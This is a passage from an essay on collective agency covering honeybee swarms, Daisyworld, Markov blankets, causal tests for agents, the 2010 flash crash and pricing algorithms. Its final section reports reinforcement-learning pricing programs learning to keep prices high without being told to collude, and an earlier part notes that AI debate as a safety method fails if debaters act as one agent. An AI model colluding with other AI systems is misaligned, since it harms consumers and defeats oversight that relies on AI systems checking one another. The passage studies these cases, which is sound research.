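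Scouts also interrupt one another. A stop signal is a short vibration that a scout delivers while butting a dancer with her head, and a dancer who receives enough of them stops dancing. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) gave two swarms a choice between identical boxes and marked the visitors to each box with a different colour of paint. Before the swarms decided, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the rival box and only 24 from scouts marked at their own. In two other swarms, which were given only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

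Nobody prevented the bees from signalling, so the evidence about what the signals achieve comes partly from models. In an earlier model without stop signals, scouts convert one another directly. Two equally good sites then produce a deadlock, because whenever one gains a majority, more of its scouts switch to the other. In the model where scouts aim stop signals at rivals, enough signalling breaks the deadlock, and the swarm settles on one of the two sites at random. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm should settle on that one. Stop signals thus remove a conflict that would keep the swarm from acting, which nobody does for a generation of voters with three conflicting majorities.

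The swarm does not need unanimity either. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, recorded the piping sounds scouts make to get the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Piping began once there were at least 10 to 15 scouts at one box, even if the dancers were still almost evenly divided. One swarm started preparing to leave three times in a single afternoon. It stopped once when the scouts deserted both boxes, and twice when storm clouds gathered.

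### Spoiling the favourite

Before their trials with five boxes, Seeley and Buhrman let three swarms begin choosing between a large box and a small one. By early afternoon in one trial, nine scouts were visible at the large box and only one or two at the small one. At 12.30 the researchers widened the entrance of the large box from 15 to 60 square centimetres, a size bees dislike. Scouts abandoned it at once, their numbers at the small box rose, and at 13.28 the swarm took off towards the small box. The other two swarms also switched when the researchers made their preferred box worse.

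Here the swarm's plan changes but its goal stays the same. You could have predicted the switch by assuming that the swarm wants the best home it can find and using what you knew about the boxes. The swarm also responds to evidence about options it has not yet taken. Scouts had inspected the boxes, but none of these swarms had lived in either one, and none ever moved in, because the researchers kept the queen caged at the starting point.

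Daisyworld has no equivalent of a scout bee. Its daisies respond to the current temperature around them, so white daisies would not spread in advance if the sun were about to brighten suddenly. If daisies of a third colour would regulate the planet better, this could make no difference to the system until such daisies were already growing.

Daisyworld does better on whether different mechanisms could produce the same outcome. Watson and Lovelock stress that the stabilising effect does not depend on how the daisies influence the temperature, and the clouds partly support this. But the result does not hold in every version. Wood and colleagues mention one on a grid, in which bare squares turn black or white according to the proportions of the two colours. It regulates the temperature only if new daisies copy a neighbour.

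*Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes a second mechanism for house-hunting. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* choose the best available nest within a few hours without dancing. Each scout slowly leads one nestmate at a time to the site she has found, and waits longer before recruiting if the site is poor. When enough scouts favour a site, they start carrying nestmates there. However, the comparison with honeybees is between species, and Pettit's test of variable realization applies to a single system.

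A single swarm probably passes as well, though the evidence is weaker. Swarms chose the large box whether their scouts found it early or late. Losing sites also drop out for more than one reason. Besides the effect of stop signals, scouts dance less each time they return from a site, so support for a poor site soon runs out unless other scouts start dancing for it. *Moving without a purpose*, an experimental study of how swarms find their way, explains that better sites keep their support longer because their scouts begin with longer dances.

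A critic can still look for a rival description that does not mention what the swarm wants. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, the share of scouts committed to site i, written x<sub>i</sub>, changes at the rate

γ<sub>i</sub>x<sub>u</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub>x<sub>u</sub>x<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>ji</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>,

where x<sub>u</sub> is the share of scouts who are not committed to any site. From left to right, the terms stand for scouts who find the site themselves, scouts who lose interest in it, scouts whom dancers recruit, and scouts whom supporters of other sites stop. As in the equation for drivers on a ring road, no term represents what the whole group prefers.

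But to use this equation you need a set of rates for every site. Before any scout has left the cluster, someone who knows only the sizes of the five boxes can predict that the swarm will take the large one, and in Seeley and Buhrman's trials that prediction would have been right four times out of five. The critic could shorten the rival to "scouts dance more for better boxes, and dancing attracts more scouts". That predicts the choice equally well, but not that the swarm will put off leaving when a storm approaches, so the critic has to add a clause for that, and perhaps others. "It wants to get safely to a good home" covers all these circumstances, which is the kind of unity Bennett asks for.

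A honeybee swarm's unity as an agent is modest, since it covers little beyond choosing a new home, a task that takes a few days.

### Statistical boundaries

Some theorists would count Daisyworld as an agent along with the swarm. They rely on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which starts from the idea that living things persist by keeping their states within certain bounds. We can describe them as doing this by minimising free energy, roughly a measure of how badly their implicit predictions fit what they sense.

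To apply the principle, you need a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Its proponents use a Markov blanket, a set of variables b that separates internal states μ from external states η in the sense that

P(μ, η | b) = P(μ | b) × P(η | b).

Once you know b, the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives you no more information about the outside. For a cell, b might be the state of its membrane. Proponents divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. They interpret the internal states as inferring what is happening outside and the active states as acting on it.

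Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Markov blankets of life* that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that many small systems with blankets can form a larger one with its own. But blankets may be far more common than life. According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a defence of the principle, essentially all systems with enough variables have them. It also suggests that a weaker notion of "soft blankets" may help with objects such as candle flames. If a blanket were enough for agency, the overattribution objection would be correct.

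In *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale*, Rubin, Heins and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to a simple model of the Earth's climate. The total mass of living things is the internal state, and the sunlight the Earth absorbs is the external one. Surface temperature and carbon dioxide form the blanket. They fitted a formula that estimates sunlight from biomass, and in their simulations the estimates correlated at 0.88 with the actual values. When they cut the link between biomass and the carbon cycle, the correlation fell to almost zero. They also raised the surface temperature to 47°C, and it returned to normal in about 750 years. They conclude that the Earth system can be read as inferring changes in sunlight and acting on them.

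The best-known criticism of such readings is *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021). Markov blankets began as a tool for simplifying calculations in statistics. Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets in this sense "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They contrast them with what Baltieri (2021), a co-author, describes as a "seemingly realist use", in which the blanket is the actual boundary of an agent. They warn against confusing a scientist's inferences with inferences made by the thing she is studying. An astronomer can infer roughly where the moon is from the tide at London Bridge, but that does not mean the Thames is inferring the moon's position.

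An interpretivist cannot simply borrow this objection, because Dennett's account rejects any sharp line between successfully modelling something as a believer and its being one. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, also disputes the critics' distinctions, but from the side of the free-energy principle. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on the dispute, places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", and List says the same about agency on Dennett's account.

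The interpretivist should object that the model adds nothing, rather than that it is only a model. Rubin and colleagues already had equations for biomass, carbon dioxide, temperature and sunlight, and these equations produce the correlation and the recovery from 47°C. Saying that the biomass infers the sunlight does not improve any of their predictions, just as attributing a desire to move backward to a traffic jam does not improve predictions about the jam. The inference would add something if it led us to expect something that the equations left out.

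A correspondence between a system's internal states and its environment does not show successful regulation either. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) describes two controllers that receive a random binary signal and have to produce a matching output. Their sensors, memories and actuators make the same number of errors, but one controller is wired to reproduce the signal and the other to invert it. The same amount of information passes through both at every stage, yet the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. An interpretivist might say that the inverting controller wants its output not to match, but she would still be ascribing different goals to the two controllers, which nobody could do from the amounts of information alone.

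Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that different papers define the Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent. They also give a counterexample to one of the principle's original central results, though they add that the general ideas may still be worth pursuing.

### Selection history

Seeley and Buhrman offer another reason to treat the swarm as a unit: natural selection has made it good at choosing a home. Groups can evolve this sort of organisation when selection between groups outweighs selection within them. A colony that moves into a bad cavity is likely to leave fewer descendants, whichever of its scouts made the mistake.

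Daisyworld is a single planet with no competitors and no offspring. Richard Dawkins argued that selection among its daisies might ruin the climate, because a daisy that saved energy by making no pigment would enjoy the mild weather at the others' expense, and its descendants would spread. In the original model, a daisy's colour benefits the daisy itself before it affects the planet, so regulating the climate requires no sacrifice. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that random mutation and natural selection among the daisies can widen the range over which the temperature stays steady. But Wood and colleagues point out that the agreement between the daisies' local and global effects is a special case and not particularly common in the real world.

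Other defenders of Gaia appeal to what Rubin and colleagues call "selection by survival alone", the idea that arrangements that destabilise the climate do not last, so the ones we find are likely to be stable. This may explain why the Earth has stayed habitable, but lasting a long time would be a poor sign of agency, since a hard boulder on a beach has also outlasted softer ones.

An interpretivist cannot count the swarm as an agent and Daisyworld as a mere mechanism on the ground that only the swarm has the right evolutionary history. If two systems behave alike, and would go on behaving alike under any interference, the intentional stance predicts both equally well. Suppose engineers built a fleet of drones that chose charging stations the way bees choose cavities. The fleet would have no evolutionary history, but anyone who could predict the bees could predict the drones. Making history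 a condition of agency would mean giving up interpretivism, just as making inner workings a condition does.

History would also be a poor basis for sorting the cases. Natural selection produced the *Sphex* wasp's inflexible routine with the cricket too, and a company that opened last month has no lineage.

An interpretivist may still use history as evidence, since a system's evolution is often a guide to what it ought to want. This helps with a weakness that Seeley and Buhrman acknowledge in the bee experiments. They judged which boxes were good by which ones the bees preferred. If we then say that swarms want good homes, we risk choosing the desire to fit the behaviour, as with the lectern. The researchers partly avoided this by establishing the preference with some swarms and testing it on others. We can also use natural selection to predict, independently of the bees' choices, that colonies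 in 40-litre boxes should survive and reproduce better than colonies in 15-litre ones. If they did not, we could still predict a swarm's next choice by saying that it wants a large box, but we would have less reason to say that it wants a good home.

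## A causal test for collective agents, tried on learning programs and voters

When Seeley and Buhrman widened the entrance of a box, they changed what the swarm would gain by flying there, and the swarm flew somewhere else. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition on this kind of experiment. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently.

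A firm that wants profit would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them, but a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same if somebody fitted a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which says that something is an agent if we can compress its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal. The rock is ideal for stopping water, so a definition based only on what things actually do might count it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a single choice between left and right is too short to compress, but a system that makes only one such choice can still change it.

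### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy. It lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

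If it steps left, the probability is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese steps right.

Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, so that q = 0.1. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should switch to stepping left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the mouse now usually slips to the wrong side (p = 0.25). If both change, stepping right is best again. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right does as well as the real one at first, but it keeps rolling right whatever the experimenters change.

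The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change. If the experimenters move the cheese once without warning, the mouse will go the wrong way, and they will learn nothing about what it wants.

Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. The mouse adapts to the ice, so it evidently cares where it lands. But suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If it then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

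Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a similar idea to tell intended outcomes from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect. By this test, humanity does not intend to heat the planet, because people would still burn coal for electricity if the planet were certain to warm by the same amount whatever they burned.

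A thermostat passes Pettit's test of perturbability, because it responds when you cool the room, but it fails the causal test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, a program that learns by trial and error is generally not an agent by their definition once training is over and its policy is frozen, but the training process is.

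Including the creation process in the test helps explain where a system's apparent goals come from. But it also makes the rock count as an agent again, since a plumber who chose it to block the pipe would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. An interpretivist who wants to know whether the rock or the thermostat is itself an agent should leave the plumber and the thermostat's designers out of the test.

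### Replacing several agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this approach to groups by asking when a model with one agent can replace a model with several. They start from causal games, which are diagrams showing each player's decisions and goals, the chance events, and how all of these affect one another. A player's policy is a best response if no other policy would give the player a higher expected payoff, given what everyone else is doing.

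They then use causal abstraction, a precise condition for a simple model to stand in for a detailed one. It requires a kind of dictionary. One part, τ, translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and another, ω, translates interventions. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P<sub>detailed</sub>(τ(outcome) | y) = P<sub>simple</sub>(outcome | ω(y)).

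In other words, you get the same answer whether you intervene on the parts and summarise what happens, or translate the intervention and use the simple model to predict the result. A group is a collective agent if this works for a model in which the group is a single player making best responses. This gives the robustness reply a mathematical form.

### The actor and the critic

Their first example is a common design for learning programs. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's payoff is −(reward − prediction)<sup>2</sup>, so it does best by predicting accurately, whether the reward is high or low. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for the action it picks, so neither program is trying to maximise the reward itself.

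Suppose the actor can press one of two buttons. The left button turns on a lamp with probability 0.2 and the right button with probability 0.9. A reward follows with probability 0.8 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. The best prediction of the probability of reward is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for the left button and 0.73 for the right, so the actor presses the right one. If we swap the two reward probabilities, so that a reward is more likely when the lamp is off, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor presses the left one.

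If we swapped the rewards but kept the critic's predictions the same, the actor would keep pressing the right button. Only the two programs together respond to the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, whatever the probabilities, the pair chooses an action that a single reward-maximising agent could have chosen, so the one-agent model is an abstraction of the two-agent one. Kenton and colleagues had already drawn both diagrams but had not shown why the simpler one was legitimate.

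Researchers who picked the wrong diagram could overlook a danger. If they represented the critic as the only agent, they would conclude from standard methods that the system had no incentive to influence the lamp, but in practice the whole system learns to influence it.

The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are as good as they can be, and it covers only interventions on the actor, the lamp and the reward. If you forced the critic to rate the wrong button higher, the actor would press it, and the one-agent model could not represent this intervention because it has no critic. This is a weak objection to calling the pair an agent, since knowing what a shopper wants doesn't tell you what she will do if a surgeon stimulates her brain either. But anyone who uses the test has to decide which interventions the one-agent model must cover.

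### Goals that fit anything

We can describe any object, even a lectern, as an agent with constant utility, meaning that its payoff is always the same. This description never leads to a false prediction or a useful one. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same information in at least two contexts.

Taken literally, the definition counts a wooden door as a non-trivial agent. The door swings freely in a dry climate and sticks in a damp one, so it responds differently to the same push, and a constant utility is consistent with both responses. The definition requires the behaviour to change but does not require the utility to explain the change. The experiments with the mouse suggest adding a test of whether the system stops adapting when its behaviour no longer affects its utility. A mouse that wants cheese stops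 adapting once its steps have no effect on whether it gets any, but the door would stick in the damp even if nothing depended on its opening.

Requiring a utility that forbids some behaviour would not be enough. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) represent a system's supposed goals and beliefs as an imaginary environment in which the system may or may not succeed, and they interpret it as trying to succeed at least once. They prove that every system has an interpretation of this kind. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is even an interpretation on which any other behaviour would have been worse. We get this interpretation by attributing to the system the belief that doing anything else would remove all chance of success. A stuck door, for example, can be interpreted as believing that it would lose all chance of success if it opened.

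The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says its results call into question whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle. This would be a problem for interpretivism if an interpretation only had to fit the behaviour. But you cannot write down the door's belief until you know everything the door will do, so attributing it predicts nothing new. The attribution amounts to Dennett's bit map plus a desire. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot tell us which attributions are more natural or useful, and suspect that a belief like the door's would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent.

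In 2021, Virgo and colleagues proposed a stricter test of fit for a system's internal states. We assign a belief to each state, and whenever the system receives an input, its next state must correspond to the belief that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would produce. For example, a device might count red and green balls as someone draws them from a bag and puts them back. If it starts with no idea of the proportions, then after seven reds and three greens it should expect another red with probability 8/12. After one more red, that probability should rise to 9/13. We can interpret the device's counters as holding these beliefs, but not if it misses every other red ball.

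Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a goal and require the system's actions to be the best given its beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters.) The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true, so the device could reason perfectly about a bag that does not exist. Biehl and Virgo explicitly offer this as an alternative to comparing how well different stances predict.

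This approach rules out many arbitrary interpretations, but an interpretivist cannot use it as her criterion, because a consistent interpretation may still predict no better than a description of the counters. To apply the approach to a company, she would also have to say what the company's internal states are, which is a functionalist's question.

### Parts that never change their policies

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent under three conditions: none of its members ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere, the description of the group keeps all the information on which the members act, and every intervention in the group-level model corresponds to some intervention on the parts. This is because, under these conditions, the group never changes its policy either.

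The condition about information matters because a coarse description can make a system's policy seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose an office block has a hundred thermostats with different fixed settings. Cold days are colder in a harsh winter than in a mild one, so more heaters turn on. If we describe each day only as "cold" or "warm", the building will seem to have adopted a new policy, although each thermostat is doing what it always did. The apparent change disappears once we record the actual temperature.

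The same reasoning could exclude a honeybee swarm. If each bee follows a fixed inherited rule and we record everything the scouts perceive, then a widened entrance is only new information, and the swarm responds to it with its old policy. Even a person would fail the test if we described her as following one fixed rule with her whole life's experience as input. To count either as a non-trivial agent, we have to treat some of what it learns as a change of context instead of as information.

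This choice also affects the use Jørgensen and colleagues have in mind. In one proposed safety method, AI models debate each other so that each will expose the other's mistakes. The method would fail if the debaters acted as a single agent, so a proof that they could not would be reassuring. But a language model whose weights never change can still behave very differently after reading a long conversation, and what the proposition implies about the debaters depends on whether we describe this as a new policy.

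### Five countries vote on pollution

Most groups will not match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely simulated countries matched one. They created 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 people and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q<sup>2</sup> − d × Q<sup>2</sup>,

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. People therefore benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the total.

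The simpler model has only five players. Each country has a utility of the same form, with its own constants A, B and D, and its best response is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences by reducing *a*, as a tax or a campaign might. For each change, they worked out what the countries would do if every citizen were a player. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such cases to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 new ones. They compared its errors with those of a baseline forecast that the changes would make no difference.

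They tried three voting systems. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the third, a randomly chosen citizen acts as dictator.

| Voting system | Improvement over the baseline | Error of the baseline | Error when countries are agents |
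|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Median | 89% | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| Random dictator | −9% | 4.65 | 5.08 |

The first result was almost guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives another utility of the same form. The one-agent model of each country is therefore exactly right, and any error comes from the network's learning. The median result is more informative, because the set-up did not ensure that a country run by its middle voter would behave as if it had a utility of that form. It is still an easy case, since citizens who vote on a single number cannot face the discursive dilemma.

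A country that picks a random dictator for each decision does what one rational person wants each time, so any single decision looks sensible. But its goals change with every draw, and nobody can predict who will be drawn, which is presumably why even the baseline does badly.

The baseline is weak. To show that attributing preferences to the countries is useful, we would want to compare the model with a network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences. A sceptic could also object that the translation uses information about all 1,000 citizens, so the group-level prediction depends on knowing the members. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, but they point out that five countries' best responses can be much easier to calculate than those of a thousand voters. The model may also help answer questions such as how one country would react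 to another's new policy.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a single system a score based on how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than chance does. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best forecast based on wanting cheese has an average log-probability of

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

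while a coin toss has ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. In the language of compression, knowing the goal saves about 0.28 bits per choice for the first mouse and one bit for the second.

The score is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect, and it is lower when a goal is easy to achieve. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a small simulated world from one square to as many as four, the score of an agent with the best possible policy fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident, whether that record is good or bad.

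Because the comparison is with chance, a high score does not show that a goal predicts better than a simple mechanical rule would. If we let a system's own actions count as its goal, every system that behaves without randomness gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. We should instead score it on something the text might bring about.

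### What the modeller has to choose

People who agree on the facts can disagree about whether two players form one agent, because they may assume different standards of rationality. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent in charge of both choices would pick 1 twice. But if two separate players both choose 0, each is making a best response, since neither gains by switching alone. They can therefore stay at the worse outcome, so they are not a collective agent, although they want exactly the same thing.

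If each player instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose 1 and they do form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that other standards of rationality may suit AI systems that interact with copies of themselves or can inspect one another's parameters. An interpretivist can at least decide which standard applies by seeing whether the players actually get stuck.

Kenton and colleagues' method has the opposite problem. When they apply it to a human and a robot with a shared payoff, it assigns every decision to one agent, which they regard as a mistake. The results also depend on which variables are in the model. If the model records where the mouse lands but leaves out the cheese, the method identifies position as the mouse's goal.

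Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that difficulties like this are fundamental. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow? They conclude that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such scores only measure how well a formal model fits a system.

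Dennett could accept most of this, since how well a given model fits is a matter of fact, as is the success of the intentional stance. In practice, though, researchers who leave out the variable a group is actually pursuing may still wrongly conclude that the group has no goal.

The calculations are also much harder for groups. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can each smell the cheese and watch the other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects the second to think. In practice, the work of solving such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

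The test can also require a very large number of experiments. The simplest procedure that Kenton and colleagues describe checks whether one variable affects another by holding all the others fixed, and it may have to repeat this for every combination of their values. With twenty yes-or-no variables, that means up to 262,144 combinations for each of 380 ordered pairs. Faster methods exist, but they usually need extra assumptions. Researchers also can't rerun a car market thousands of times to see what Ford would do.

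Software is more promising, because researchers can restart the same group of programs repeatedly with different payoffs. They would still have to make sure that the programs received information about each change and had time to adjust to one another. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that their models describe groups that have already settled into a stable pattern, whereas programs that learn from each other sometimes keep cycling through the same strategies.

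## Trading algorithms in the 2010 flash crash and in learned collusion

On 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds at the bottom of a steep fall in US share prices. Nobody can rerun a stock market, but the pause gives some idea of how a market full of programs responds when it is interrupted.

In the 2010 flash crash, prices plunged and recovered in about 36 minutes, and it is natural to say that the market panicked.

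### A sell order and a hot potato

The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings that September. According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the day began with worrying news about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000.

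At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold. The company had made at least as large a sale within the previous year, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

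Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell constantly but hold very little. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records identifying the accounts on both sides of every trade. It classes 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded E-minis that day as high-frequency traders. These 16 did 29% of the trading, but together they rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order to sell 75,000.

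They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by about 3%. With few other buyers left, they began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their net holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%.

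All this trading affected the mutual fund's program, because it counted every trade as volume. Suppose V<sub>t</sub> contracts change hands in minute t, of which B have nothing to do with the program, and each contract it sells changes hands k times within the minute. Then

V<sub>t+1</sub> = B + 0.09 × k × V<sub>t</sub>.

If the first buyer keeps each contract (k = 1), volume settles about 10% above B. If k is 5, volume settles at nearly twice B, and the program sells nearly twice as fast as it would have on the original volume. If k is 12, volume and sales grow every minute until the order is complete or something else stops them. This model is much simpler than the real market, but the regulators found that the program did sell faster as volume rose. Other traders had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

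The E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before 2:45:28, by which time standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010) told the Senate Banking Committee of a drop of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in roughly half a second. Several traders had together sold just 1,100 contracts.

### Five seconds without trading

The exchange's computers halt trading in E-minis when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six points. They did so for five seconds at 2:45:28, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new opening price. The price steadied, and by 3:08 it had risen 6.4% and was nearly back to its level before the crash.

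If the market had wanted to fall, it should have resumed its fall after the pause or found another way down, just as a honeybee swarm headed for another box when Seeley and Buhrman spoiled its favourite. Instead, the E-mini rose after the pause.

Some shares went on falling after 2:45 until they traded for a penny, but others traded for $100,000. Firms that have to quote prices at all times can meet this obligation with placeholder prices, far from anything they expect to trade at. When enough firms withdrew their real offers, only the placeholders remained. A desire to fall would not explain the trades at $100,000, even if it might seem to explain those at a penny.

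Selling continued during the recovery. The mutual fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began, and it kept selling until about 2:51 while the price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues also counted the trades of "fundamental" buyers and sellers, their term for traders who ended the day having mainly bought or mainly sold. During the fall, the fundamental sellers sold a net total of about 6,200 contracts a minute, while the fundamental buyers bought only about 3,700. During the recovery, selling slowed to about 4,900 a minute and buying rose to match it.

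The pause happened only once, and the fall in prices triggered it, so low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause therefore cannot prove that stopping the programs caused the recovery, but it counts against the idea that the market had a goal and kept pursuing it.

### What "the market panicked" predicts

The recovery is less of a problem for the claim that the market panicked, since a frightened crowd may also calm down if it gets a moment to think. Some people in the market were frightened. Several firms told regulators that they feared a cataclysm they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of shares had fallen at once. Their systems had paused automatically, and a significant number of firms stopped trading after assessing the risks. But this was the fear of particular people, and it helps explain the trouble in individual shares more than the earlier plunge in the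 E-mini.

The high-frequency programs behaved much as usual during that plunge. Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in the programs' holdings with changes in price, and found that the relationship during the fall did not differ significantly from that on the previous three days. In an earlier version of the paper, they remark that nobody could tell which day was the crash from graphs of these holdings with the dates and prices removed. The programs got rid of contracts quickly every day, but on 6 May few other traders were willing to take them. Slower traders who also made a business of buying and selling throughout the day did change their pattern.

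We can predict more about flash crashes by modelling feedback among separate traders than by saying that the market panicked. In the simulated market of *Rock around the Clock* (2014), flash crashes occur when fast traders leave a wide gap between the prices at which they will buy and sell, and crowd onto the selling side together. If traders cancel their orders more often, crashes become more frequent but shorter, which we could not have predicted from the idea of panic alone.

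*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates traders that cannot panic. They have what economists call zero intelligence, which here means that they do not adjust their behaviour over time in response to volatile prices. The simulation includes one large seller modelled on the one in 2010. Buy orders briefly vanish, and the price crashes and recovers. However, the simulation does not reproduce the long unsettled period that followed the real crash, because its traders keep no memory of the crash. To explain that period, we probably do need to know how real traders responded to what they had just seen.

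A regulator can also use the feedback model to work out what to change, such as making selling programs take account of price or briefly stopping trading when there are too few buyers. Someone who thinks "the market panicked" might also propose a pause, but that description doesn't identify the rule about 9% of volume. Like the jam on the ring road, the crash was a real pattern, but attributing a desire to the whole does not help to predict it.

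### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The fall in the E-mini ended after a five-second interruption, but some programs produce price patterns that return after a disturbance. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program chooses from 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous round. Its whole strategy therefore comes from a table of 3,375 numbers, one for each possible choice in each of 225 possible situations.

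Each number, called a Q-value, estimates how much profit a price will eventually bring in a given situation. After every round the program updates the one it has just tried:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how far one round can change the estimate. The discount factor δ is the weight the program gives to profits one round later, and it was 0.95 in the main experiment. The programs pick prices at random at first and gradually shift to picking the price with the highest Q-value.

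Nobody told the programs to collude, and they had no way of communicating except through their prices. Calvano and colleagues usually let them play until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took hundreds of thousands of rounds and sometimes millions. They measured the result by

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they do as well as a monopolist. With various settings for learning and experimentation, the average was between 0.7 and 0.9.

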